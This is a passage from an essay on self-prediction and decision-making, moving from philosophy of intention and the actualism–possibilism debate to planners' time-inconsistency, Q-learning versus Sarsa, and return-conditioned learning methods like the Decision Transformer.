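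Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting such methods to embedded agents for future work. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows one difficulty, which also arose with random exploration in Newcomb's problem. If each twin makes its own random draw, an agent will sometimes defect while its twin cooperates. The defecting agent then receives a payoff of 5, so it could learn to defect.

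## How a decision turns a possibility into an expected act

At 7:50 on Tuesday, Ana decides to catch the 8:10 train, and from then on she expects to be on it. She tells a friend which carriage to look in and stops thinking about where to park. Her expectation comes from her decision, so she doesn't need to watch what she does to find out what she will do, as an agent that models itself does.

Ana's colleague can use her decision too. If she texts him that she is taking the train, and he knows she has carried out 98 of her last 100 such decisions, he can raise his probability that she will take it from 0.9 to 0.98. Ana knows her own record and could reach the same figure from it. Philosophers disagree about whether her expectation rests on evidence of this kind or comes with the decision itself.

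### Two questions about one journey

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each answers. Anyone can ask *whether Ana will* take the train and use evidence about her to answer. Only Ana can settle *whether to* take it, based on considerations such as the train being quicker. Answering yes to either question leads to expecting her to be on the train. A player who predicts that she will lose a match and a player who decides to throw it both expect to lose, but the first would cite her opponent's strength as her reason and the second would cite what she gains by losing.

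Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in Ana's brain and tell her, credibly, that they will make her decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. She is sure that she will walk, but being sure doesn't make her walk. To walk intentionally, she still has to decide to, and she will do so for reasons such as the fresh air.

Hieronymi concludes that a person can be certain that she will do something and still decide to do it, which counts against even the weak version of the crowding-out thesis. A woman may trust her therapist's prediction that she will adopt a child before she sees the reasons that will persuade her. As she comes to see them, her confidence in the therapist should grow. Deciding is pointless only where the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, as with a genetic condition that may become a terminal illness whatever the patient does.

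The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the term *practical knowledge* for the knowledge people have, without observing themselves, of what they are intentionally doing. Marušić and Schwenkler explain in *Agency and Evidence* that this knowledge rests on the agent's reasoning about what to do. Anscombe claimed it only for present action, but she treated "I am going to" similarly. When the words express an intention, the speaker's grounds are reasons "suggesting what it would be good to make happen". Walking down the hill, Ana knows that she is going to the station because she is walking in order to get there. Her colleague, watching from a window, has to infer it from her direction. If Ana absent-mindedly turns into the car park, her error is in what she does. Soteriou quotes Anscombe's description of this kind of error as "not one of judgment but of performance".

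But if Ana carried out only half of her decisions, she could hardly know where she would be at 8:10 just by making one, so evidence about her seems to matter after all. Marušić and Schwenkler accept this and compare it to arithmetic. Someone who does a long calculation correctly knows the result without observing anything, but she loses that knowledge if she learns that she often makes mistakes in such calculations, even if she made none this time. Similarly, evidence can undermine practical knowledge even though that knowledge doesn't rest on evidence. Hieronymi also thinks that people may rely on their own agency until something shows that they can't. This explains why Ana needn't consult her record on an ordinary morning, but it also means that someone with a bad enough record can decide without knowing what she will do.

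### Epistemic freedom

David Velleman explains the expectation by identifying it with the decision. On his view, as described in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016), Ana's decision to take the train is her belief that she will take it, a belief that she recognizes will bring about the act. Velleman supposes that agents want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. So if Ana is torn between the two journeys, expecting to take the train gives her a further motive to take it, which may be enough to make her do so. Expecting to drive could have led her to drive instead. Like the bank's depositors, she has two forecasts available, each of which would come true if she accepted it.

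Velleman calls this position *epistemic freedom*, the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions "without risk of being wrong". His example is a doctor who announces, in front of a nurse, where the nurse will take a patient. The nurse will follow the doctor's word, so the doctor can correctly predict any destination within reason, even if all the evidence already shows which one he will name. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's contrast between two kinds of openness. The future is metaphysically open if the laws and the present state of the world don't settle how it will turn out, and epistemically open if they don't settle how one must describe it to be correct. Velleman thinks people mistake epistemic openness for metaphysical openness, which would explain why choices feel open even in a deterministic world.

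Joyce and Ismael hold a variant in which the belief is about the decision rather than the act. In their view, believing "I decide to take the train" is itself deciding to take it, much as saying "I promise" is promising.

Fernandes objects that a person can be justified in a belief once she has it without having been justified in forming it. In an example she adapts from Rae Langton, a boy called Carlo gets whatever he expects Santa to bring, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Carlo would get a toy bear if he expected one, but he has no justification now for believing that he will get one. Similarly, before Ana decides, she does not have both evidence that she will take the train and evidence that she will drive.

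Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the ordinary demand for evidence doesn't apply to beliefs about acts that are up to the believer, because the reasoning that leads to such a belief also settles whether it is true. This distinguishes Ana from Carlo, because he doesn't reach his belief by considering which toy to buy. But the reply relies on Ana's reasons for taking the train, and these don't include the fact that a belief would fulfill itself. Both of her predictions would come true, so their truth is no reason to prefer either. Expecting to hop to the station might even make her hop, but it wouldn't give her a reason to.

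Fernandes also doubts that epistemic freedom explains the feeling of freedom. She imagines Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim into a crocodile-infested river if he believed he was going to. He knows he is too frightened to form that belief, so swimming doesn't seem open to him. Velleman therefore has to add that agents seem able to form the relevant beliefs at will, which is as puzzling as the freedom he set out to explain. Fernandes finds an explanation like Kapitan's more promising, in which an act seems open partly because the agent doesn't yet know what she will decide. The woman who trusts her therapist is a problem for that explanation, if Hieronymi describes her correctly.

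### Resolving against the evidence

When Ana commutes, her evidence and her decision both support expecting the same journey. Marušić's marathon runner decides to run, but her evidence leaves it uncertain whether she will. In Marušić and Schwenkler's version, she has an 80% chance of winning a place in the lottery and, if she wins one, an 80% chance of running the race. She can sensibly decide to run *if she gets a place*, but not to run *if she runs*. If she treats the second 80% as a forecast while also making her decision, she has to say something like "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't."

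Marušić and Schwenkler advise her to treat the figure as a measure of difficulty, and to ask whether the race is worth the effort and how to make failure less likely. If she expects to lose her nerve, for example, she might spend the last week watching films about runners. Her decision can make an exception for an injured ankle, which would give her a reason not to run, but not for simply wanting to stay in bed, which wouldn't.

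But the runner and other people may also need the forecast. If she is deciding whether to book a hotel room that she can't cancel, a one-in-five chance of wasting the money matters. The philosopher Stephen White points out in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) that, to manage themselves responsibly, people who know they are prone to procrastination or anger often have to predict when they will choose badly. Hieronymi would let the runner use the same evidence both to plan her training and to predict her behavior, although Hieronymi grants that this may leave Marušić's challenge unanswered.

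One possible answer is that she can intend to run without being certain that she will. "I will run" would then express a commitment and the 80% would express a credence, so the two wouldn't contradict each other. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that even if intentions aren't beliefs, a person's intentions and beliefs have to cohere. They are right, but coherence may require only that she not intend what she is sure she won't do, and an 80% chance of success easily satisfies this.

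### What stays open after the decision

From 7:50 until the train doors close, Ana can change her mind without new evidence. But once the nurse has left with the patient, the doctor has to keep assuming that they will reach the operating theater unless he gets new evidence, even though his own words sent them there. Soteriou concludes, against Velleman, that a decision can't just be a self-fulfilling prediction.

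On Soteriou's account, her future stays open in one respect until she completes the act. Her earlier decision controls what she does that morning only as long as she keeps acting on it, for instance by putting on her coat and leaving in time. He calls this remembering *to* take the train, as distinct from remembering *that* she decided to take it, which she could still do next year.

Soteriou also claims that Ana's later conduct helps to make it true that she determined her own behavior at ten to eight. He accepts that whether someone has made a decision at a given time therefore depends on what she does afterward, though he denies that this involves backward causation. This is the hardest part of his account to believe, because if a phone call one minute later made Ana forget the whole matter, most people would say that she had decided and then forgotten. But his explanation of openness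 doesn't need this claim, since Ana can regard the journey as still hers to change regardless of what makes her earlier act a decision.

### Intentions as parts of a plan

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, explains intentions by their role between deciding and acting. As Ferrero (2022) summarizes the theory in *Agency and time*, people can't reach distant goals in one step, so they settle some matters in advance and build partial plans around them. They fill in the details later and keep the parts of the plan consistent.

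Ana's intention to catch the 8:10 affects her next few minutes in three ways. First, it makes her less likely to reconsider, so she doesn't compare the journeys again when it starts to drizzle. Second, it rules out incompatible options, so when a neighbor asks for a lift to the ring road at eight, she says no without considering whether she would enjoy the company. Third, it means she has to work out how to catch the train. The station is a ten-minute walk away, so she has to find her rail pass and leave by eight.

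An intention differs from both a desire and a forecast. Ana can want to take the train and also want to drive, but she can't consistently intend both. If she intends to take the train, she has to look for her pass, but her colleague can be sure that she will take the train without having to look for it himself.

One objection to Bratman is that a person could give herself a reason to do anything just by intending it. If Ana foolishly decided to walk to work along the motorway, she would seem to acquire a reason to climb the fence. A defender can reply that consistency requires her only to either take the means or give up the end, and here she should give up the end. But if consistency lets her give up the end, it is harder to see why she should stick to any plan that no longer looks best. Ferrero reports that Chrisoula Andreou, who models a person as a series of momentary agents, asks why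 the present one should defer to an earlier one's values. Bratman answers that stable plans are part of what makes someone a single agent who governs her own life over time.

Computer scientists have built Bratman's theory of intention into programs. In the IRMA architecture, an agent has intentions as well as beliefs and desires, and it plans with limited time and computing power. Ferrero notes that researchers can make such an agent stubborn, opportunistic or capricious by varying how it revises its intentions.

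Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal definition of intention in 1990, in a logic of belief, goals and time. An agent's beliefs pick out the histories she considers possible, and her goals pick out the ones among these that she has chosen to pursue. She has a *persistent goal* that p if and only if:

1. She believes that p is not true now.
2. On every history she has chosen, p becomes true later.
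3. She will not drop this goal before she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

With the logical operators spelled out as words, this is:

P-GOAL(p) = BEL(not p) ∧ GOAL(later p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(p) or BEL(never p), not GOAL(later p)]

To *intend* an act a is to have the persistent goal of having done a just after believing that one was about to do it:

INTEND(a) = P-GOAL(DONE[BEL(a happens next), then a])

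The belief in the second formula excludes acts the agent does without realizing it. Ana wouldn't carry out her intention by boarding the train while sleepwalking.

The third condition makes Ana's commitment fanatical, because she would have to keep aiming for the train even after a friend offered her a faster lift. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define goals relative to a further condition q. The agent may drop such a goal if she comes to believe that q is false. If q is "the train is the quickest way", Ana can accept the lift. The definition still doesn't determine how often she should check whether q holds, a question Bratman addresses with his idea of stability.

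### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 that separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for carrying it out. Suppose a billionaire offers Ana a million euros if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, she will receive the money in the morning and can keep it even if she doesn't drink the toxin. She may not create a separate reason to drink it, such as a contract that would fine her if she didn't.

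By tomorrow afternoon Ana will either have the money or not, so drinking will bring her only a day's illness. She can see this tonight. Soteriou concludes that she can't intend to drink if she believes her future self will have no reason to.

Hieronymi's two questions explain why. A person forms an intention by settling whether to do something, but the million euros bears only on whether it would be good to *have* the intention, not on whether to drink. Being certain of drinking would not be enough to win either. If Ana knew that someone was going to force the toxin down her throat, the scanner would detect a confident expectation but no intention.

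Marušić's advice about difficult acts doesn't help Ana either. The runner who wants to stay in bed can resolve to run in spite of the odds because she has no good reason to skip the race. Drinking the toxin is easy, but tomorrow Ana will have an excellent reason not to do it.

On Velleman's account, the answer depends on how strongly she wants to act as she expects. If that desire is weaker than her wish to stay well, the belief "I will drink" wouldn't make itself true, and she has no epistemic freedom to accept it. If the desire is stronger, she could win the money by accepting the belief, and she would then drink. But she would be adopting a belief for money, and a theory that identifies intentions with beliefs has to explain how she could do that.

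Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, Ana doesn't intend to drink if she is sure that she won't. She drinks on none of the histories she considers possible, and therefore on none of those she has chosen, so the second condition fails. The third fails as well, because she would drop the goal once the money arrived. Making the goal relative to "the prize is still to be won" would allow her to drop it then, but the second condition would still fail.

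The stability that Bratman attributes to intentions doesn't ensure that the agent in the toxin puzzle can win the million. If she had the intention at midnight and never reconsidered it, she would drink the toxin. But she will have all morning and an obvious reason to reconsider, so she can't count on persisting. An agent disposed to carry out a plan because adopting it was worthwhile, a disposition called resolute choice, might be able to count on it, and she would then collect the million and spend the next day ill.

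## Whether to predict or to choose one's own later acts

By the time Ana could drink the toxin, she would have no reason to. In many other plans, the later step would be well worth taking, but the planner expects not to take it.

Professor Procrastinate is the standard example. A graduate student asks him to review a paper she will soon present as a job talk. He can write the review, but if he agreed to, he would freely fail to do it.

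| What he does | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the review | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so she gets mediocre comments from someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Agrees and doesn't write it | No job offer |

Holly Smith introduced the professor in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed him in an influential 1986 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), *actualists* say that he should decline, because declining would turn out better than agreeing. *Possibilists* say that he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts he can perform over his life. Both sides accept that he can agree and write the review, and that he won't. They disagree about whether "agree and write" is one of the options that determine what he should do now.

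### The case for each side

The actualist argument is strongest when the stakes are high. Suppose the student would die if the professor agreed to write and then didn't. Possibilists still say that he ought to agree, however bad the result. They reply that his unconditional duty is to agree and write, but that he also has a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write. This softens the verdict, but he can give the student only one answer, and on their view his unconditional duty is still to agree, which would lead to her death.

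Actualists also point out that a friend who knows the professor should advise him to decline. Possibilists can accept this, because good advice need not be true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, when hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. An adult should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to turn right.

Possibilists object in turn that actualists let people escape duties by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today.

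Louise (2007), in *Moral Demands and Not Doing the Best One Can*, describes the related possibilist objection that people who base a choice on their own future failure, when they will still be able to respond to reasons, fail to treat themselves as agents. She cites Lloyd Humberstone's example of a doctor in a concentration camp who is going to torture a prisoner. It would be perverse for the doctor to reason that he ought to give the man an anesthetic because he is going to torture him anyway.

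But Hájek's reply about agency, that onlookers predict people's choices all the time, applies to failures too. In another of Louise's examples, two people are drowning and two bystanders could each save one. If the second bystander does nothing, the first should obviously try to save both victims, even though the second is just as capable of responding to reasons. If the professor's own failure is different, it must be because he has a kind of control over it that the first bystander lacks over the second.

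*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter, who separate how to evaluate options from which set of options to consider. If the set is "agree" and "decline", the professor ought to decline. If it contains whole courses of action, he ought to agree and write. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument that he can still do everything he ought to do. His duty to decline depends on the fact that he wouldn't write if he agreed, so if he did agree and write, he would have had no such duty.

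To give this answer, Jackson and Pargetter have to deny that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them, since on their view the professor ought to both agree and write but ought not to agree. The professor still has to know which set of options to use when he answers the student.

### What the professor controls now

On several intermediate views, an agent's options depend on what the agent can secure at the time of choice. Smith distinguished two kinds of ability. The professor can write the review in the first sense because he can agree now and will then be able to write it. He can write it in the second sense only if wanting now to write it would lead him to do so. If nothing he wanted or intended today would get the review written, he has only the first ability. Smith thought it pointless to prescribe acts on the basis of the first ability alone, because agents couldn't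 make practical use of the prescription.

In another version of the story, the professor has both abilities. If he agreed, he would be lying, because he would have decided from the start not to write. But if he decided today to agree and write, he would do both. A simple actualist still tells him to decline. On Smith's revised view, he ought to agree and write, since deciding to do so today would be enough.

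In *Actualism Has Control Issues*, Cohen and Timmerman (2016) argue that simple actualists treat similar predictions differently for no good reason. In their example, Suzy, a sadistic doctor, can give her patient Sid two shots of a complete cure or two shots of a partial cure that would give him half as many years. Any other combination kills him. She is going to give him nothing. If she started the partial cure, she would finish it, but if she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second shot.

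Actualists say that Suzy ought to start the partial cure. They disregard the prediction that she won't give a first shot, but rely on the prediction that she would withhold the second shot of the complete cure. Cohen and Timmerman stipulate that she has the same kind of control over both shots, so they see no moral basis for treating the two predictions differently.

Their alternative uses *intentional control*, which an agent has over a later act if she can now form intentions that would lead her to perform it. If Suzy's present intentions can secure only the first of the complete cure's two shots, she should start the partial cure. If they can secure both, she should give the complete cure, and the prediction that she would withhold the second shot is irrelevant. Likewise, the professor's duty depends on whether anything he can intend today would lead him to write the review.

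One objection is that a bad enough character still removes duties, since it can make every present intention ineffective. Critics raise this objection against Douglas Portmore's *securitism*, a related view on which an agent's options are the courses of action she can now secure with intentions and attitudes she may permissibly have.

An agent who can't control a later act now may also be able to control it when the time comes. Jacob Ross imagines Sally, a decent woman whose character kidnappers will corrupt. Nothing she can intend now would stop her from killing someone in five years, and the best she can now ensure is that she kills only one person. In five years, however, she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. On Portmore's view, the best plan open to her today includes one killing, which will be wrong when the day arrives. Ross instead requires her at each time to do the best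 she can then, holding fixed only what isn't up to her at that time. Sally may therefore be right to prepare today for what she predicts she will do, but her prediction doesn't permit her to do it later.

### Three ways through a decision tree

Economists study a similar problem in people whose preferences change. In the 1950s Robert Strotz modeled a person with a separate utility function for each period, who may therefore rank the same two rewards differently depending on when she chooses. She has three ways to plan:

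- A *naive* planner picks the plan that looks best now and ignores the fact that she will want something else later.
- A *sophisticated* planner predicts her later choices and works backwards from them.
- A *resolute* planner picks the plan that looks best now and keeps to it.

Peter Hammond's 1976 example is a person who would most like to try a drug briefly and then stop, and would least like to become an addict. But once she has tried it, she will prefer to continue. A naive planner tries it and becomes addicted, a sophisticated planner never starts, and a resolute planner tries it and stops. Her three outcomes have the same order as the professor's, but he may still believe that writing the review is best while he fails to write it. Hammond treated changes in preference as one problem, whether they happen by themselves or result from earlier choices.

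*Sophisticated present bias*, by Collins, gives a numerical example of how a preference can reverse. An agent chooses between 100 dollars next week and 110 dollars in two weeks. She multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95 for each week of delay, and by another 0.95 if there is any delay. Suppose Ana has these preferences and will make the final choice next week, but can sign a contract today that locks in 107 dollars in two weeks and removes the other two options.

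| Outcome | Value to Ana today | Value to Ana next week |
|---|---|---|
| 110 dollars in two weeks | 110 × 0.95³ = 94.31 | 110 × 0.95² = 99.28 |
| 107 dollars in two weeks, by contract | 107 × 0.95³ = 91.74 | 107 × 0.95² = 96.57 |
| 100 dollars next week | 100 × 0.95² = 90.25 | 100 |

Today Ana prefers 110 dollars to 100, but next week the 100 will be available immediately and she will prefer it. The tree has two decision points. Today she signs or doesn't sign, and if she doesn't, next week she takes the 100 or waits for the 110.

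- If she is naive, she doesn't sign, because she expects to wait for the 110. Next week she takes the 100.
- If she is sophisticated, she starts with next week's choice and sees that she would take the 100. Not signing is therefore worth 90.25 to her today, so she signs the contract for 107.
- If she is resolute, she doesn't sign, and next week she waits for the 110.

The extra factor for any delay causes the reversal. Without it, Ana would value the later payment next week at 110 × 0.95 = 104.50 and still prefer it to 100. Ferrero reports that even philosophers who think people may rationally discount the future usually approve only of this steadier kind, called exponential discounting.

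Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book, and Ana's case illustrates its appeal. She values the 110 above the contract's 107 both today and next week, so by either standard she is worse off if she is sophisticated. A critic can answer that the contract will no longer be available next week. Ana will then have to choose between 100 now and something she values at 99.28, which raises Andreou's question about deferring to an earlier self. According to Ferrero, Richard Holton answers that people make resolutions precisely to avoid reconsidering under temptation.

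Even if being resolute is rational, Ana may not manage it. If q is the probability that she would keep her resolution, not signing is worth 94.31q + 90.25(1 − q) today, which exceeds 91.74 if q is above about 0.37. She must therefore predict her own resolve to decide whether to rely on it, and if she overestimates it, she may do as badly as a naive planner.

Experiments on how people plan have produced mixed results. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found that a majority were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive. A planner's type is hard to identify from a single choice. In Ana's tree, for instance, naive and resolute planners both refuse the contract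 and differ only in next week's choice.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

A program that learns from rewards must also make some assumption about its later acts. It can keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it performs act a in state s. After performing a, it receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. To update Q(s, a), it needs a value for s′, which depends on what it does next.

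*Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the best next act:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

*Sarsa* uses the next act a′ that the program's policy actually selects:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In both rules, α determines how far the estimate moves, and γ again discounts later rewards. Sarsa's name comes from the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′. Suppose the best act in s′ has an estimated value of −10, but the program selects one estimated at −110. Q-learning uses −10 to update the previous act's estimated value, while Sarsa uses −110.

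Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the two methods on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The program starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the program back to the start. Future rewards aren't discounted. The program can move up, down, left or right. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but with probability 0.1 it picks one of the four at random, so that it keeps exploring.

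Q-learning learns the shortest path, which takes 13 moves and runs right along the edge. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid but earns more reward during learning. In Sutton and Barto's graph, its total reward settles at roughly −25 per episode, compared with roughly −50 for Q-learning.

The random moves explain the difference. A quarter of them go down, so on each square along the edge the program has a 0.1 ÷ 4 = 2.5% chance of stepping off by accident. Over all ten squares, its chance of falling at least once is about 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%. A path along the top row takes only four extra moves. Sarsa's estimates include the falls that follow from its random moves, so the edge gets a low value. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if every later move will be the best one, which would make the edge safe.

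Q-learning therefore resembles a naive planner and Sarsa a sophisticated one, although the program's preferences never change and its lapses are random. Sarsa's predictions don't fix its behavior, because it selects different moves as its estimates change, and its later estimates reflect the improved policy.

Q-learning's assumption can also be useful when an engineer turns off the random moves after training, because the method learns the path that is best without them. The path along the edge then earns −13, while a path along the top row earns −17. Sarsa learns the path that is best while the random moves continue, but if they gradually become rarer during learning, both methods eventually find the shortest path.

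Sarsa's estimates are noisy because each update depends on the one act it happens to select. A variant called *Expected Sarsa* averages over all possible next acts, weighted by their probabilities under the policy, much as Self-AIXI does when it predicts its later acts. Expected Sarsa did better than both other methods on the cliff task.

### Which later acts to predict

An agent makes an error if she treats a later act as open when nothing she can do or intend now would lead her to choose it. The program on the cliff makes this error when it uses Q-learning while still exploring, because its random moves override its estimates, however good they are. The professor makes it if he agrees to write the review when he would put it off no matter what he intended today.

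An agent gives up control by predicting a later act that they could change with a decision now. Humberstone's doctor predicts that he will torture the prisoner because he intends to, but he could drop that intention instead of reaching for the anesthetic. Likewise, the professor who would be lying if he agreed can't cite his future silence as a reason to decline, because that silence would result from the lie he is deciding whether to tell.

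Most cases lie between these, because present decisions affect later acts without guaranteeing them. Suppose the first-rate offer is worth 10, the second-rate offer 5 and no offer 0. If the professor has a probability p of writing the review after he agrees, agreeing is worth 10p, so he should agree if p is above 0.5. Suppose p is 0.1 if he just says yes, but 0.7 if he also clears tomorrow morning and asks a colleague to collect the review at noon. Just saying yes is worth 1, declining is worth 5, and agreeing with the precautions is worth 7. He should make a separate prediction for each plan he could adopt now, because if he used his past record of 0.1 for every way of agreeing, he would decline and overlook his best option.

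Such predictions can also reveal duties that possibilists miss. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy can play video games tonight or read the philosopher Peter Singer. He can give money to charity tomorrow in either case, but he will do so only if he reads Singer first. Either evening can be part of the best series of acts he *can* perform, so possibilists permit the video games. Actualists say he should read Singer, because that is how he can get himself to give the money.

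## Systems that act by inferring a preferred future

The professor could compare his plans by predicting what would follow each one. A program can also reason in the opposite direction, by assuming a good outcome and inferring which acts probably came before it. Researchers call this *planning as inference*. It turns choosing into a problem of updating beliefs, for which engineers already have good algorithms.

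The program needs a model that assigns a probability to every course of events, including its own acts, so it has option-credences from the start. Suppose a robot's model assigns a probability of 0.5 to opening each of two doors, and only the left door leads to the charger. When the robot conditions on reaching the charger, the probability that it opens the left door rises to 1, and it opens that door.

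### When success depends on luck

Choosing an act by conditioning on a desired return can go badly wrong when the return also depends on chance. Suppose a safe act pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so the gamble's mean payoff is 1. If the program conditions on a return of 10, it always selects the gamble, because the safe act never pays 10.

This inference is correct for somebody who has already won, since anyone who hears that a person won 10 should conclude that she gambled. It is bad advice for someone who has yet to choose, because nine in ten gamblers get nothing and conditioning on a win excludes them.

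A graded definition of success doesn't remove the problem. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable for "optimal" to each step of the model and gives "yes" a weight of exp(reward). (These weights can exceed 1, but only their ratios matter.) The program then conditions on "yes" at every step:

P(course of events | success) ∝ P(course of events) × exp(total reward)

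If every act has one certain result, the most probable course of events is the one with the highest reward, so inference finds the best plan. In the example, the acts start equally likely and get these weights:

- Safe act: exp(5) ≈ 148
- Gamble: 0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(0) ≈ 2,204

The probability of choosing the gamble is 2,204 ÷ 2,352, or about 94%. Conditioning on success also changes the odds of the gamble itself, because given success, the program wins 99.96% of its gambles. Levine describes this as the behavior of an agent that assumes it has some control over chance events as well as over its own acts.

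His correction holds chance events at their real probabilities and lets the inference change only the policy. He calls this treatment *variational*, because it looks for the closest match to the ideal distribution among those that a policy could actually produce. The two methods differ in how they value an act *a* in state *s* that earns r and leads to a new state s′:

- Full conditioning: Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp V(s′)]
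- Chance held fixed: Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)]

E is an average over what may happen next, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all acts. The program performs each act with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In the top formula, one very good outcome can dominate the average even if it is very unlikely. In the bottom formula, the safe act has a value of 5 and the gamble has a value of 1, so the gamble's probability falls to exp(1) ÷ (exp(5) + exp(1)), or about 2%.

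The remaining 2% comes from the objective, which gives a policy credit for being random as well as for earning reward. Scaling up the rewards reduces this randomness. Doubling every reward lowers the gamble's probability to 0.03% with chance held fixed, but raises it to 99.95% under full conditioning.

An agent can hold chance events at their real probabilities only if it knows those probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticizes Levine's framing on this point, because in reinforcement learning the agent doesn't yet know the system it has to control. The paper starts instead from Thompson sampling, which chooses actions according to the agent's uncertainty about the system.

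### Asking a sequence model for a high return

Many systems learn the inference from records instead of calculating it from a model. The best known is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on a fixed collection of records of past behavior. For each step, a record lists the reward still to come, the present state, and the act, in that order. The network learns to predict each act from what precedes it.

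An engineer enters a desired total reward and the starting state, and the network generates an act. The program subtracts the resulting reward from the target, enters the new target and state, and repeats. The method never compares the values of different acts. In one demonstration, the network was trained only on random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step before the goal. When the program set the target at each point to the highest return the network predicted was achievable, the network produced shortest paths.

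The Decision Transformer was competitive with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a version of Q-learning designed for fixed records, on three of four Atari games. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and CQL scored 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On simulated running and hopping tasks, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for imitation without a target. The transformer may not be essential to such results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller and simpler network, also conditioned on a desired return, matches the Decision Transformer on most of the running and hopping data.

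Chen and colleagues wrote that their system "simply outputs the optimal actions". In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed why the usual tests could make this look true. In Atari games and simulated running, repeating a successful series of actions nearly always works again. They therefore built a gambling task with three actions, one of which always pays 1, while another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The records contain each action equally often. Of the records with a return of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third the gamble, so a network conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the network has already learned the proportions correctly.

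Paster and colleagues prove that such a network reliably achieves a target only if conditioning on the target doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses to the acts. Their method, ESPER, finds targets that meet this condition. One network sorts the records into groups, and another learns to predict what the environment will do next from the group labels. Training makes the labels useless for that prediction but keeps them informative about the acts. The system then replaces each record's return with the average of its group. In the first example, the safe records would average 5 and the gambles 1, so a target of 5 would select the safe act, and no group would have an average of 10.

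| Task (best possible average = 1) | Conditioning on returns | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random element in the opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) takes a similar approach, conditioning only on what the agent controls, and reports better results than ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments. Opponents create a related problem, because a high return may reflect a weak opponent rather than a good action. An earlier method corrects for this by conditioning on the return against the worst-case opponent, but according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025), it computes that return accurately only if nothing else in the game is random.

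Another problem arises even when outcomes don't depend on luck. Suppose the records contain two drives through the same junction. One earned 8 before the junction and 2 after it, and the other earned 3 and then 6. The best combination would earn 14. If an engineer asks for 10, the network begins like the first drive, subtracts 8 from the target, and then continues like the first drive because that earns the remaining 2. It fails to combine the best parts of different drives, an ability researchers call *stitching*. Q-learning can do this because it assigns the junction a value of 6 however the car got there.

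Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, reset the target in each state to the highest return recorded from that state. At the junction this is 6, so the program takes the better second half and earns 14. Where acts have fixed results, this method does at least as well as an ordinary target. In experiments it beat the Decision Transformer. But when results vary, the highest recorded return may be due to luck. In the first example that return is 10, so the program would choose the gamble again.

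### What imitating success improves

Developers of language models often use a method closely related to return conditioning. They generate many answers, keep those that pass a test, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that if the definition of success matches what the developer wants, exact conditioning never makes the policy worse, though it may hardly improve it.

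To make the definition match when returns vary, Russo scales them to lie between 0 and 1 and counts each record as a success with a probability equal to its return. In the example, the safe act succeeds with probability 0.5 and the gamble with probability 0.1. Given success, the gamble's probability is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17%. Stricter and looser definitions give quite different results:

| What counts as success | Probability of the gamble | Average payoff |
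|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random, without conditioning | 50% | 3.00 |
| With probability return ÷ 10 | 17% | 4.33 |
| A return of at least 5 | 9% | 4.64 |
| A return of 10 | 100% | 1.00 |

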